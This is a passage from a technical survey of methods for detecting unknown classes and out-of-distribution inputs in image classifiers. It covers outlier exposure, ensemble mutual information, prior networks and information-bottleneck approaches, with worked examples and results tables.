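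The large gains from training on varied outliers may not carry over to entirely new classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed from the tiny images every picture that also appears in CIFAR, but not other pictures of the same things, so a class that is unknown in a test may have appeared among the training outliers. Dhamija and colleagues kept whole categories apart in their CIFAR-100 test, where the entropic loss raised the correct classification rate only from 0.234 to 0.350. The different designs make the two sets of results hard to compare, but a developer who expects entirely new classes should put more weight on the second.

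Synthetic outliers avoid the need to collect data. Lee and colleagues (2018), as described by Hendrycks and colleagues, trained a generative network alongside the classifier to produce images near the boundaries between known and unknown. The classifier learned to have low confidence on these images. Lee and colleagues reported that generated images could be better outliers for CIFAR than a real dataset such as house numbers. However, they tuned both networks on samples from each unknown test set, so their results don't show how well the method works on truly unknown classes. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) add in *Known Meets Unknown* that generated samples may not resemble the unknown inputs a system encounters in practice.

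Zhao, Fang and colleagues choose outliers from the incoming data to address overconfidence on unknown classes that resemble known ones. They make several copies of a trained classifier, add random noise to each copy's weights, and measure how far the copies' average prediction lies from the original one. In their data, the average moved further for inputs from known classes, so they reject inputs for which it moves little. They then train a second classifier, using the rejected inputs as examples of unknown classes, to find similar inputs among the rest. A decision tree repeats this step.

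The noise can be very large. On one dataset, its standard deviation was four times that of the weights in each layer. With that much noise, the copies' average probably depends little on the input, and the measure may mostly reflect how extreme the original prediction was, which would make it similar to confidence.

Zhao and colleagues report that their method outperformed five earlier methods on most measures across three datasets. But they put a fifth of the samples from the unknown classes in the validation data, which they used to choose the noise level and the threshold. Their results therefore apply to developers who already have examples of the classes to be rejected. The method also needs a batch of incoming inputs before it can train its later stages, and any input from a known class that the first stage rejects becomes a mislabeled training example for the next.

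A developer can check whether a set of outliers is useful without using the final test classes, by training with half of the outlier classes and testing on the other half. Dhamija and colleagues suggest this split for choosing $\xi$ and the weight of the feature penalty, but it also shows whether learning to reject one group of outliers helps the network reject another. The digit network, for example, would train on the letters A to M and be tested on N to Z. This would still not show how the network handles a script with different strokes.

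## Mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters

A developer who has no auxiliary outliers can train several networks on the same known classes and check whether their predictions agree. Ordinary training on digits doesn't determine which digit a network predicts for a Devanagari character, so networks with different random initial weights may predict different digits. The mutual information between the label and the network's parameters measures this disagreement.

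### Splitting the predictive entropy

The score comes from active learning, where an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) looked for the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the parameters, which they treated as a random variable $\Theta$. Many parameter settings fit the training data, and a posterior distribution gives a probability to each. The expected drop in this distribution's entropy from learning the label $Y$ is the mutual information between $Y$ and $\Theta$.

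Computing the drop directly is usually impractical. The entropy of a distribution over many parameters is hard to calculate, and every combination of candidate example and possible label needs a new posterior. But mutual information is symmetric, so Houlsby and colleagues computed it from the labels instead:

$$I(Y;\Theta) = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p_\theta)\bigr].$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the output for one input with parameters $\theta$, and $\bar p$ is the average output over all plausible parameters. The first term is the total entropy and the second is the average entropy of the individual models. The difference is large when the average output is uncertain but each model is confident. Choosing examples to label by total entropy alone can repeatedly select ones near a class boundary, where all the models may already give the same uncertain prediction.

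Many papers call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and call the mutual information epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A single softmax output doesn't allow this split. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a single predictive distribution represents the class probabilities as exactly known, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty.

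With $M$ networks in place of the full posterior, the mutual information is also the average KL divergence of each network's output $p_m$ from the mean output:

$$\frac1M\sum_m D(p_m\,\|\,\bar p) = \frac1M\sum_m\sum_c p_{m,c}\ln p_{m,c} - \sum_c \bar p_c\ln\bar p_c.$$

Averaging $p_{m,c}$ over the networks gives the $\bar p_c$ in the last term, so the right side is the total entropy minus the average entropy. The mean includes $1/M$ of each network's output, so the ratio $p_{m,c}/\bar p_c$ cannot exceed $M$. The divergence is therefore finite, and the score is at most $\ln M$, which is 0.693 for two networks and 1.609 for five.

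### Two networks and two digits

Suppose two networks classify only the digits 1 and 7. The table gives their outputs for three images.

| Image | First network | Second network | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident disagreement | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| Shared doubt | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
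| Shared confidence | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

The first two images have the same average output, (0.5, 0.5), so no threshold on its entropy or confidence can separate them. If the first image is a letter and the second is a badly written 1 that could be read as a 7, a threshold of 0.3 on mutual information rejects the letter and accepts the digit.

However, if the third image is a letter with a single upright stroke, both networks may classify it as a 1. The mutual information is then zero, so the score cannot distinguish the letter from a clear 1. The score also fails if the second image is a letter on which both networks are equally uncertain.

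This second failure matters for developers who train an ensemble with Outlier Exposure, which uses auxiliary outliers. The method trains every network to output uniform probabilities on an outlier, so the networks should agree on outliers and the mutual information should be almost zero. The total entropy is then close to its maximum, so it is the better score to threshold.

### Ensembles and dropout

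A real network has far too many parameters for an exact average over the posterior, so developers use a small sample of models.

A deep ensemble is a group of $M$ networks with the same design, each trained from different random initial weights. Training and classification both take $M$ times as much computation as with one network. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that this usually limits $M$ to between five and ten, which gives only a coarse estimate of the average over all plausible models.

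Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Developers normally disable it after training, but here they leave it on and run the same input through the network several times. Each pass uses a different random subset of units and counts as one model. This adds computation only at test time, but the variation between passes depends on the dropout rate, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

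*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) tested dropout on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers. With house numbers as the known classes, dropout helped, and mutual information was slightly better than total entropy (the entropy of the average output). Mutual information had an AUROC of 96.3 on CIFAR-10 images and 97.0 on LSUN scenes, compared with 96.0 and 96.3 for total entropy, and 93.8 and 93.4 for the entropy of the ordinary network.

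The results were worse with CIFAR-10 as the known data. With house numbers as the unknown data, the AUROC was 90.8 for the ordinary network's entropy, 90.6 for the entropy of the dropout average and 83.7 for mutual information. This is probably because each dropout pass was also less certain on unknown images, so subtracting the average entropy removed part of the difference between known and unknown inputs.

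### Prior networks

To avoid running several models, Malinin and Gales trained a single network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. They called it a prior network. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class:

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\mu;\alpha) \;\propto\; \prod_c \mu_c^{\alpha_c-1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c\alpha_c.$$

Here $\mu$ is a vector of class probabilities. The mean probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and a higher total $\alpha_0$, called the precision, concentrates the distribution around its mean. When every $\alpha_c$ is 1, all vectors of class probabilities are equally likely.

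The network sets $\alpha_c = e^{l_c}$, where $l_c$ is the logit. The mean is then the ordinary softmax output, and the precision is related to the free energy by

$$\ln\alpha_0 = -F.$$

Images A and B in the earlier comparison of scores had the same softmax output, but their precisions would be about 2,983 and 55. Malinin and Gales point out that the ordinary classification loss doesn't determine the precision, because multiplying every $\alpha_c$ by a constant leaves the mean unchanged. A prior network therefore needs a loss that sets the precision as well as the mean.

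The mutual information between the label and $\mu$ takes the place of the mutual information between the label and the parameters. It has a closed form, so one pass is enough:

$$I(Y;\mu) = -\sum_c\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\Bigl(\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}-\psi(\alpha_c+1)+\psi(\alpha_0+1)\Bigr).$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and standard software libraries include it. The table applies the formula to three Dirichlet distributions over three digits.

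| Dirichlet parameters | Intended for | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (101, 1, 1) | A clear digit | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.008 |
| (100, 100, 100) | A digit that could be any of the three | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |
| (1, 1, 1) | An unknown class | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |

The last two distributions have the same mean and therefore the same total entropy, but their mutual information differs by a factor of about 80.

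Training uses KL divergences between Dirichlet distributions, which also have a closed form. The target is a sharp Dirichlet centred close to the correct class for a known input, and the flat Dirichlet for an auxiliary outlier. The first version minimised $D(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{output})$ on both kinds of input. The target precision for known inputs was 1,000 for handwritten digits and house numbers and 100 for CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales also added the ordinary classification loss for house numbers and CIFAR-10.

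A prior network uses one fixed set of weights, so it does not include uncertainty about its own parameters. It learns its distribution over $\mu$ from the training targets, so the spread on unknown inputs depends on the outliers that the developer supplies. In *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Tsiligkaridis (2019) calls the need for outliers unrealistic and objects to forcing a sharp target on every known example, including the ambiguous ones. His Dirichlet network trains on known classes alone. One loss term reduces the largest prediction error, and another pushes the Dirichlet parameters of wrong classes towards 1. He reports better detection of unknown inputs than earlier methods, but neither term constrains the output far from the training data, so rejection there depends on how the network generalises.

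### Why the KL divergence changed direction

The first loss works poorly on ambiguous known inputs. If an image is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, half of the training examples like it have the target (101, 1, 1), and the other half have (1, 101, 1). Minimizing the average loss over these examples means fitting one Dirichlet distribution to a mixture with peaks in two corners. The divergence $D(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{output})$ is very large if the output gives little probability to one of the peaks, so the output has to cover both.

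The best single Dirichlet for this mixture has parameters of about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17). Its precision is 0.73, compared with 3 for the flat distribution for outliers. Parameters below 1 concentrate the probability near the corners and edges, so likely values of $\mu$ strongly favour different digits. The mutual information is 0.62, more than twice the 0.265 for an outlier. A threshold on mutual information would therefore reject the ambiguous digit before the letter.

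*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) fixed this by minimising $D(\text{output}\,\|\,\text{target})$. In this order, the average loss over conflicting labels is equivalent to a divergence from one Dirichlet whose parameters are the averages of the targets' parameters. For the ambiguous image, those parameters are (51, 51, 1). This distribution is sharp and lies halfway between the two classes, and its mutual information is 0.009, almost the same as for a clear digit.

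The same averaging applies to known inputs and outliers. Let $\beta$ be the extra weight on the correct class (100 in the example), $\gamma$ the weight of the outlier loss, and $g(x)$ the density ratio between outliers and known inputs. If the network reaches the minimum of the loss, its parameters are

$$\alpha_c = 1 + \frac{\beta\,p_I(c\mid x)}{1+\gamma\,g(x)}, \qquad \alpha_0 = K + \frac{\beta}{1+\gamma\,g(x)}.$$

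The precision therefore depends only on $g$. With ten classes and $\beta = 100$, it falls from 110 for inputs that are certainly known to 10 for inputs that are certainly outliers, and $-F$ falls from 4.70 to 2.30. An energy threshold on this ideal network rejects inputs in the order of $g$, just as it does after ideal energy training. So the two methods estimate the same quantity from the same data, although one comes from a Bayesian account of uncertainty and the other from energy-based models.

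Experiments on artificial data with three overlapping classes matched this analysis. Mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the known data after training with the first loss, but low on the known data and high outside it after training with the reversed loss. The reversed loss also improved classification. Without an additional loss, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.7% with the first loss, 7.5% with the reversed loss and 8.0% for an ordinary network.

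### Detection results

The 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10 trained the prior network with the first loss, using CIFAR-100 images as auxiliary outliers. They trained the ordinary network and its dropout version only on known classes. These are the AUROCs for three unknown datasets.

| Network and score | House numbers | LSUN scenes | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, entropy | 90.8 | 91.4 | 88.7 |
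| Dropout, entropy | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 83.7 | 89.3 | 86.9 |
| Prior network, entropy | 98.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Prior network, mutual information | 98.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 98.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 |

Differential entropy is the continuous version of Shannon entropy, applied here to the Dirichlet density. It is highest for the flat distribution.

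The prior network performed best on all three datasets, but its entropy and mutual information gave the same results, so its advantage came from training, probably largely from the outliers. A fairer test would compare it with Outlier Exposure using the same outliers. Malinin and Gales attribute the small differences between scores to the data, because CIFAR-10's classes rarely overlap, leaving little ambiguity for the extra scores to remove.

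They then made digits ambiguous by adding strong noise to the images during training and testing. The unknown inputs were Omniglot characters, which come from many alphabets. The AUROC fell from 98.8 to 58.4 for the ordinary network's entropy and from 99.3 to 79.1 for mutual information from dropout. Mutual information did help here, because it excludes the uncertainty between digits that the noise creates.

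The AUROC of the prior network's mutual information fell much further, to 22.3, while that of its differential entropy was still 99.8. An AUROC of 22.3 means that noisy digits usually had higher mutual information than unknown characters. The first loss probably explains both results. If it gave noisy digits parameters below 1, as in the example above, their mutual information would be higher than that of outliers. Their differential entropy would be lower, because the flat Dirichlet distribution has the highest differential entropy.

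In 2019, Malinin and Gales compared both versions with an ensemble of five networks, scoring all of them by mutual information. The prior networks for CIFAR-100 used TinyImageNet as auxiliary outliers. The AUROCs for the prior networks are averages over five random initialisations.

| Known classes, unknown inputs | Ensemble of five | Prior network, first loss | Prior network, reversed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
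| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN scenes | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 78.9 | not reported | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN scenes | 85.6 | not reported | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | not reported | 57.8 |

The last two rows show how strongly a prior network depends on its training outliers. It separated CIFAR-100 from LSUN perfectly, but from CIFAR-10 only slightly better than chance. The ensemble did much better on CIFAR-10 without any outliers. Malinin and Gales attribute the failure to the classifier's accuracy and the choice of outliers rather than to the loss. The perfect score on LSUN may overstate how well the network detects unknown classes, since it may have learned a property that LSUN and TinyImageNet share, such as traces of image resizing.

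Mutual information is also a weaker score for finding inputs from known classes that the model misclassifies. With dropout on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on this task was 90.4, against 92.5 for confidence. This is expected, because mutual information leaves out doubt that all the models share, and such doubt often leads to mistakes.

### Disagreement and lack of knowledge

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the decomposition but dispute its interpretation. They argue that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than a lack of knowledge.

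Suppose there are two classes, and every probability of the first class between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This distribution often represents complete ignorance. The total entropy is 0.693 and the average entropy is 0.5, so the mutual information is 0.193. Suppose instead that half of the models assign probability 1 to the first class and half assign probability 1 to the second. The mutual information is then 0.693, the maximum, although this distribution rules out every intermediate probability. A developer who rejects inputs with mutual information above 0.3 would accept the first input, about which the models provide the least information, and reject the second.

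Mutual information can also change when the spread of the predicted probabilities stays the same. If the probability of the first class is uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.7, direct calculation gives a mutual information of 0.039 bits. Moving the interval to between 0.45 and 0.85 raises it to 0.043 bits. Wimmer and colleagues report a much larger increase, from 0.04 to 0.08 bits, which doesn't match this calculation. Their objection is still correct in principle, but the effect seems too small to matter much for rejection.

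To reject unknown classes, mutual information only needs to be higher for unknown inputs than for known ones, so it doesn't have to measure ignorance perfectly. This is a reasonable defence of the score for an ensemble tested on suitable unknown inputs, but a weaker one for prior networks, which are trained to produce a flat distribution on outliers. The flat distribution doesn't have the highest mutual information, which is why a network trained with the first loss could rank ambiguous digits above outliers. Differential entropy avoids this problem.

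Experiments on synthetic images partially support both positions. Wimmer and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons, an unknown class. One was a deep ensemble, and the other used a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network and samples from it. Both gave polygons a higher total entropy than rectangles. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase was mutual information, whereas in the ensemble the average entropy rose too. Total entropy on the polygons was about five times higher with the Laplace approximation than with the ensemble. A developer therefore cannot transfer a threshold from one procedure to another, and should compare mutual information with total entropy before choosing which measure to use.

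Researchers have since looked for better measures. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the entropy decomposition as arguably the most common approach, but acknowledges the challenge from Wimmer and colleagues and develops measures for individual labels. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* compares the Bayesian approach with credal inference, which represents uncertainty with a set of distributions without assigning probabilities to them. A new measure of disagreement would not help if all the models gave the same confident wrong answer.

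### Whether the models disagree on unknown inputs

More training data can make this problem worse. In the earlier example of an unknown class hidden by normalisation, every network that has perfectly learned the known classes gives the same output, with 98% confidence. An ensemble of such networks has zero mutual information, even though there is a 90% chance that the input is unknown. Better learning makes the models agree wherever known inputs occur, no matter how common unknown inputs are there.

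The training data doesn't determine the networks' outputs for inputs unlike those it contains, so how much they disagree there depends on their design and random initialisation. Larger networks could disagree more, because they can fit the same data in more ways, or they could disagree less, if training leads them to similar solutions. Wimmer and colleagues found very low mutual information in most of their experiments, and the average entropy of their ensembles fell considerably when they gave each member more capacity. But these results don't establish whether larger members agree more on unknown classes. A developer can test this by training one ensemble of small networks and one of larger networks, then comparing their mutual information on the same held-out classes.

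Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label to assign, while rejection depends on whether any known label applies. A network trained to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck, because its training didn't require it to learn the features that distinguish dogs from vehicles. They argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods don't remove this mismatch.

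They illustrate the problem with a network trained on three classes of CIFAR-10 (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a Mahalanobis score on the features had an AUROC of only 0.537. If every member of an ensemble learned such features, they would all tend to label dogs as cats, and their mutual information would be low. Greater scale didn't solve the problem. For four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features to separate known from unknown images, using examples of both, and it could not separate them fully on the harder datasets.

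This is a strong argument against assuming that disagreement will reveal every unknown class. Disagreement can still be useful, because different networks may learn different features, and the ensemble of five had AUROCs between 89.5 and 93.2 with CIFAR-10 as the known data. Whether the networks disagree on a given unknown class has to be tested, and classes that share their distinguishing features with a known class are the most likely to be missed.

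Li and colleagues extend the objection to training with outliers, where it seems weaker. The precision of an ideal prior network depends on the ratio of outlier density to known density, which does relate to whether an input belongs to a known class. However, the ratio describes the outliers used in training. The prior network trained to reject TinyImageNet learned such a ratio, but it still accepted many CIFAR-10 images as members of CIFAR-100's classes.

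## Controlling what the learned representation keeps

If a network's features for dogs overlap with its features for cats, every score computed from those features will overlap too. Some methods therefore control during training how much information about the input the network's internal representation retains. Researchers disagree about whether it should retain less or more.

### The information bottleneck and the rate

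Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ its known label and $Z$ the representation. An encoder turns each input $x$ into a distribution $e(z\mid x)$, and the network draws $z$ from it. The information bottleneck trains the encoder to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\,I(Z;X).$$

The first term rewards information about the label. The second charges for all information about the input, and $\beta$ sets the price.

Nobody can compute either term exactly for images, because both involve averages over all possible inputs. The variational information bottleneck replaces the unknown distributions with two learned ones: a classifier $q(y\mid z)$ and a density $m(z)$ that approximates the average encoding of the known inputs. The loss for one example is

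$$-\ln q(y\mid z) + \beta\,D\bigl(e(z\mid x)\,\|\,m(z)\bigr).$$

The KL divergence averaged over the known inputs equals $I(Z;X)$ plus the divergence of the true average encoding from $m$. It is therefore an upper bound on $I(Z;X)$, exact when $m$ matches the average encoding. The classification term similarly gives a lower bound on $I(Z;Y)$.

In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) use the KL divergence for a single input, which they call the rate, as a rejection score. They treat a high rate as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

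A one-dimensional example shows what the rate measures. If $m$ is a standard normal distribution and the encoding is normal with mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, the rate is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(a^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\bigr).$$

With $s = 0.5$, an encoding centred at 0 has a rate of 0.32 and one centred at 3 has a rate of 4.82. Narrowing the central encoding to $s = 0.1$ raises its rate to 1.81, even though it is still centred at 0, the most familiar location. The rate therefore depends on how precise an encoding is as well as on where it lies. The rate is zero when the encoding equals $m$, so a threshold on the rate accepts a strange input if the encoder maps it close to $m$.

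### Clothing, digits and noise

Alemi and colleagues trained their classifier on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grey images of ten kinds of clothing. The encoder was a convolutional network that produced a normal distribution in only three dimensions, and $m$ was a mixture of 200 normal distributions. The classifier's accuracy was 92.8%, almost the same as the 92.9% of an ordinary network of the same design.

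They tested both networks on random noise, on MNIST digits and on mirrored images of the clothing. The table gives FPR95.

| Inputs to detect | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, entropy at temperature 100 | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 79.5 | 0.6 | 43.8 | 9.6 |
| MNIST digits | 78.4 | 41.9 | 63.3 | 27.3 |
| Clothing flipped left to right | 86.7 | 77.1 | 81.1 | 73.0 |
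| Clothing flipped upside down | 64.5 | 38.5 | 45.0 | 34.4 |

Within the bottleneck network, the rate beat entropy on all four sets. On the digits, it also beat the ordinary network's entropy at a temperature of 100, but on noise that temperature-scaled entropy was much better. Alemi and colleagues say a high temperature also improved the bottleneck network's results, but they don't report the figures. The table therefore doesn't show whether the rate beats temperature-scaled entropy within the same model.

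The temperature $T$ helps because it changes what entropy measures. When $T$ is large compared with the differences between logits, entropy is approximately $\ln K - \sigma^2/(2T^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the logits across the $K$ classes. A threshold on this entropy then rejects inputs whose logits are close together. Unlike ordinary entropy, this score still distinguishes moderate from very large differences in the logits.

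For open-set recognition, rejections in the two rows of flipped clothing are false rejections, because an upside-down coat is still a coat. The digits are the only new classes in the test.

The rate was also worse at finding the classifier's mistakes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions, entropy accepted 44.8% of the wrong ones and the rate accepted 63.1%. Raising the ordinary network's temperature to 100 also made mistakes harder to detect, increasing the share of wrong predictions accepted from 45.3% to 83.0%. This fits the earlier distinction between doubt and unfamiliarity, as do some individual images. One handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate although the network assigned its label with certainty. In a version with two-dimensional encodings, two of the ten test images with the highest rates showed two pairs of trousers side by side, and the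 network labelled both images correctly. A rate threshold would reject these images as unusual even though they belong to known classes.

### Several centres instead of one average

Of all distributions, the average encoding $m$ has the smallest average KL divergence from the individual encodings, so it acts as a centre for the training data. Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) build on this property in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*. They argue that one centre is too few for complex data and replace it with a codebook of several, $q_1,\dots,q_k$. Their approach is named after rate-distortion theory, which studies how far data can be compressed for a given average error.

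Their method, the Distance Aware Bottleneck, assigns each encoding to the centres by probability. If $\pi(j)$ is the share of training inputs assigned to centre $j$, and $D_j(x)$ is the divergence of the input's encoding from that centre, the assignment is

$$\pi_x(j) \;\propto\; \pi(j)\,e^{-\alpha D_j(x)},$$

and the rejection score is the expected divergence, $\sum_j \pi_x(j)\,D_j(x)$. With two equally common centres at divergences of 1 and 5 and $\alpha = 1$, the nearer one gets 98% of the weight and the score is 1.07. Training alternates between updating the network, the assignments, the centres and their shares. With a single centre, the loss is the same as that of the variational bottleneck. With one centre for every training example, nothing is compressed.

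The main experiment used a large image network trained on CIFAR-10, with ten centres in eight dimensions. These are average AUROCs over ten runs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| Variational bottleneck with a ten-part mixture | 0.715 | 0.663 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.970 | 0.916 |
| Distance Aware Bottleneck | 0.986 | 0.922 |

The codebook did slightly better than the ensemble with about a fifth of the parameters (36.5 million against 182 million). Its accuracy was a little lower, at 95.9% against 96.6%.

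The variational bottleneck did much worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, even though its $m$ was a mixture with as many components as the codebook had centres. This is a reason for caution about the clothing experiment. Both bottlenecks compress, so compression alone can't explain the codebook's success. Apostolopoulou and colleagues attribute that success to how they fit the centres, which uses the whole encoding of each input instead of a single random draw from it.

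On ImageNet, the codebook method used 1,000 centres and detected the 2,000 unknown images in ImageNet-O with an AUROC of 0.743, against 0.642 for an ensemble. A version that left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only the added layers and the codebook reached 0.732, so the method is practical for someone who can't retrain a large model. The ensemble classified more accurately, at 78.4% against 76.1% and 74.7% for the two codebook versions. Its entropy was also better than the codebook score at finding mistakes on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.951 against 0.930.

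### What compression can throw away

The argument against compression is that it may discard a detail that doesn't help tell the known classes apart but is the only sign of an unknown one. Suppose a network has to separate 1s from 7s, which are equally common. A bar at the top appears on every 7 and on no 1. A second bar, through the middle, appears on 90% of the 7s and 10% of the 1s. If the images differ only in these two bars, the information in nats is as follows.

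| Representation keeps | $I(Z;Y)$ | $I(Z;X)$ | Objective at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bar only | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.624 |
| Both bars | 0.693 | 1.018 | 0.591 |

The top bar already determines the label, so the middle bar adds cost and no benefit. Training with this objective discards it.

Suppose the unknown inputs are plus signs, which have a middle bar but no top bar. If the representation keeps both bars, the density ratio $g$ is 20, because only 5% of the known inputs have that combination. If it keeps only the top bar, a plus sign looks like any 1, and since 1s are half of the known inputs, $g$ is 2. If one input in a hundred is unknown and the losses are those of the earlier example, the optimal rule rejects inputs with $g$ above 19.8, so it rejects the plus sign in the first case and accepts it in the second.

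The penalty applies only to details that vary among known inputs in ways the rest of the representation doesn't predict. If the middle bar appeared on every 7 and no 1, the penalty would be no larger for keeping both bars than for keeping one, and the objective wouldn't determine which the network used.

Zhao and Cao (2022) make a similar argument in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*. A network that recognises dogs by their heads can ignore their bodies, so it may confidently call something a dog because it has a feature resembling a dog's head. They therefore train a second network on the known inputs to learn a different representation that still predicts the same label. The rejection score combines both representations. If the first points to "dog" and the second to "bag", the input is probably unknown.

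Their mathematical justification is weaker than the example. It starts from the chain rule for a first representation $D$,

$$I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(X;Y\mid D).$$

The last term is the information about the label that $D$ does not capture. Zhao and Cao assume that a second representation captures exactly this remainder and shares no information with $D$. But in the example of the 1s and 7s, the top bar captures all the information about the label, so the remainder is zero. The middle bar is useful because it repeats part of what the top bar shows, and on its own it carries 0.368 nats about the label. The dog's body is useful for the same reason. A second representation helps to expose an unknown input because it normally agrees with the first, and Zhao and Cao's assumption rules out this redundancy.

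### Maximising information about the input

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *M2IOSR*, train the encoder to increase $I(X;Z)$, which the bottleneck reduces. They argue that a network should not map different inputs to similar features, and that features strongly tied to the input help it recognise unknown classes.

They can't compute $I(X;Z)$ directly either, so they train a second network, a discriminator, to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. A matching pair consists of an image's early features and its final 32-number representation. A mismatched pair takes the two from different images. The encoder and the discriminator together maximise

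$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matching}}[\ln\sigma(T)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[\ln(1-\sigma(T))],$$

where $T$ is the discriminator's output and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. One discriminator looks at the whole image's features and others at small regions, at several layers of the network.

With the best possible discriminator, this loss equals twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two kinds of pair, minus $2\ln 2$, so its value isn't the mutual information in nats. Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence and never exceeds 0.693. A representation that identified each of 50,000 training images would have a mutual information of 10.8 nats, but the loss stops improving once the discriminator can reliably match images to their representations. Sun and colleagues chose Jensen-Shannon divergence because KL divergence has no upper limit.

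M2IOSR also has a term that limits the information its encoding $Z$ keeps about the input. For an image of class $k$, it adds the KL divergence of the encoding from a normal distribution centred on a learned point for that class. Averaged within a class, this divergence is an upper bound on the information that $Z$ carries about the input beyond its class. The method therefore partly favours compression, because it rewards information about the input but penalises the part that distinguishes members of the same class. The penalty has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 and 1.0 for the whole-image and regional terms that reward information.

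Training then continues with ordinary classification, and the trained system rejects inputs whose confidence is below 0.95. Mutual information shapes the features but is not part of the rejection score.

Sun and colleagues averaged the F1 score over the known classes and a single class that grouped all the unknown ones. A class's F1 score combines the share of its inputs that the system identifies correctly with the share of the system's labels for that class that are right. For the first three datasets in the table, they treated six random classes as known and four as unknown. For the last row, they treated four kinds of vehicle as known and 50 kinds of animal as unknown.

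| Dataset | Ordinary confidence | Best earlier method in the comparison | M2IOSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.768 | 0.837 | 0.892 |
| House numbers | 0.725 | 0.776 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.733 |
| Vehicles against 50 kinds of animal | 0.637 | 0.695 | 0.744 |

Accuracy on the known classes was almost unchanged. When the ten digits were the known classes and characters from many alphabets were the unknown ones, the score rose from 0.595 with ordinary confidence to 0.924.

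Sun and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. Maximising mutual information improved the results, and adding the class-centred divergence clearly improved them further. All these tests used a threshold of 0.95. A change that only lowered the network's confidence on every input could raise the F1 score at that threshold without making the network any better at ranking known inputs above unknown ones. AUROCs for the same variants would show whether the ranking improved.

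M2IOSR criticises earlier methods that train a network to reconstruct every pixel, because those methods use capacity on the background. In the paper's images of cats and dogs, M2IOSR's features concentrated more on the animal than a reconstruction network's did. The bottleneck and M2IOSR are therefore both meant to discard the background, but they differ on whether to keep details of the object that the known labels don't require.

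No experiment described here isolates that question. The clothing results favour a bottleneck, the CIFAR-10 results go against the same kind, and M2IOSR changes several things at once. A developer can test it directly by training one design with several values of $\beta$, using the same scoring method each time, and measuring FPR95 on held-out classes that resemble the known ones.

### Label blindness

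Discarding details is riskier when training doesn't use labels. Some detectors learn a representation from unlabelled known inputs through a substitute task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. They then reject inputs whose representations lie far from those of the training data. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that this must fail under conditions they call label blindness.

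Their theorem has four assumptions:

- the input consists of two statistically independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$;
- $x_1$ alone determines the answer to the substitute task;
- the representation keeps everything needed for that task;
- training reaches the minimum of a bottleneck loss, so the representation keeps nothing else.

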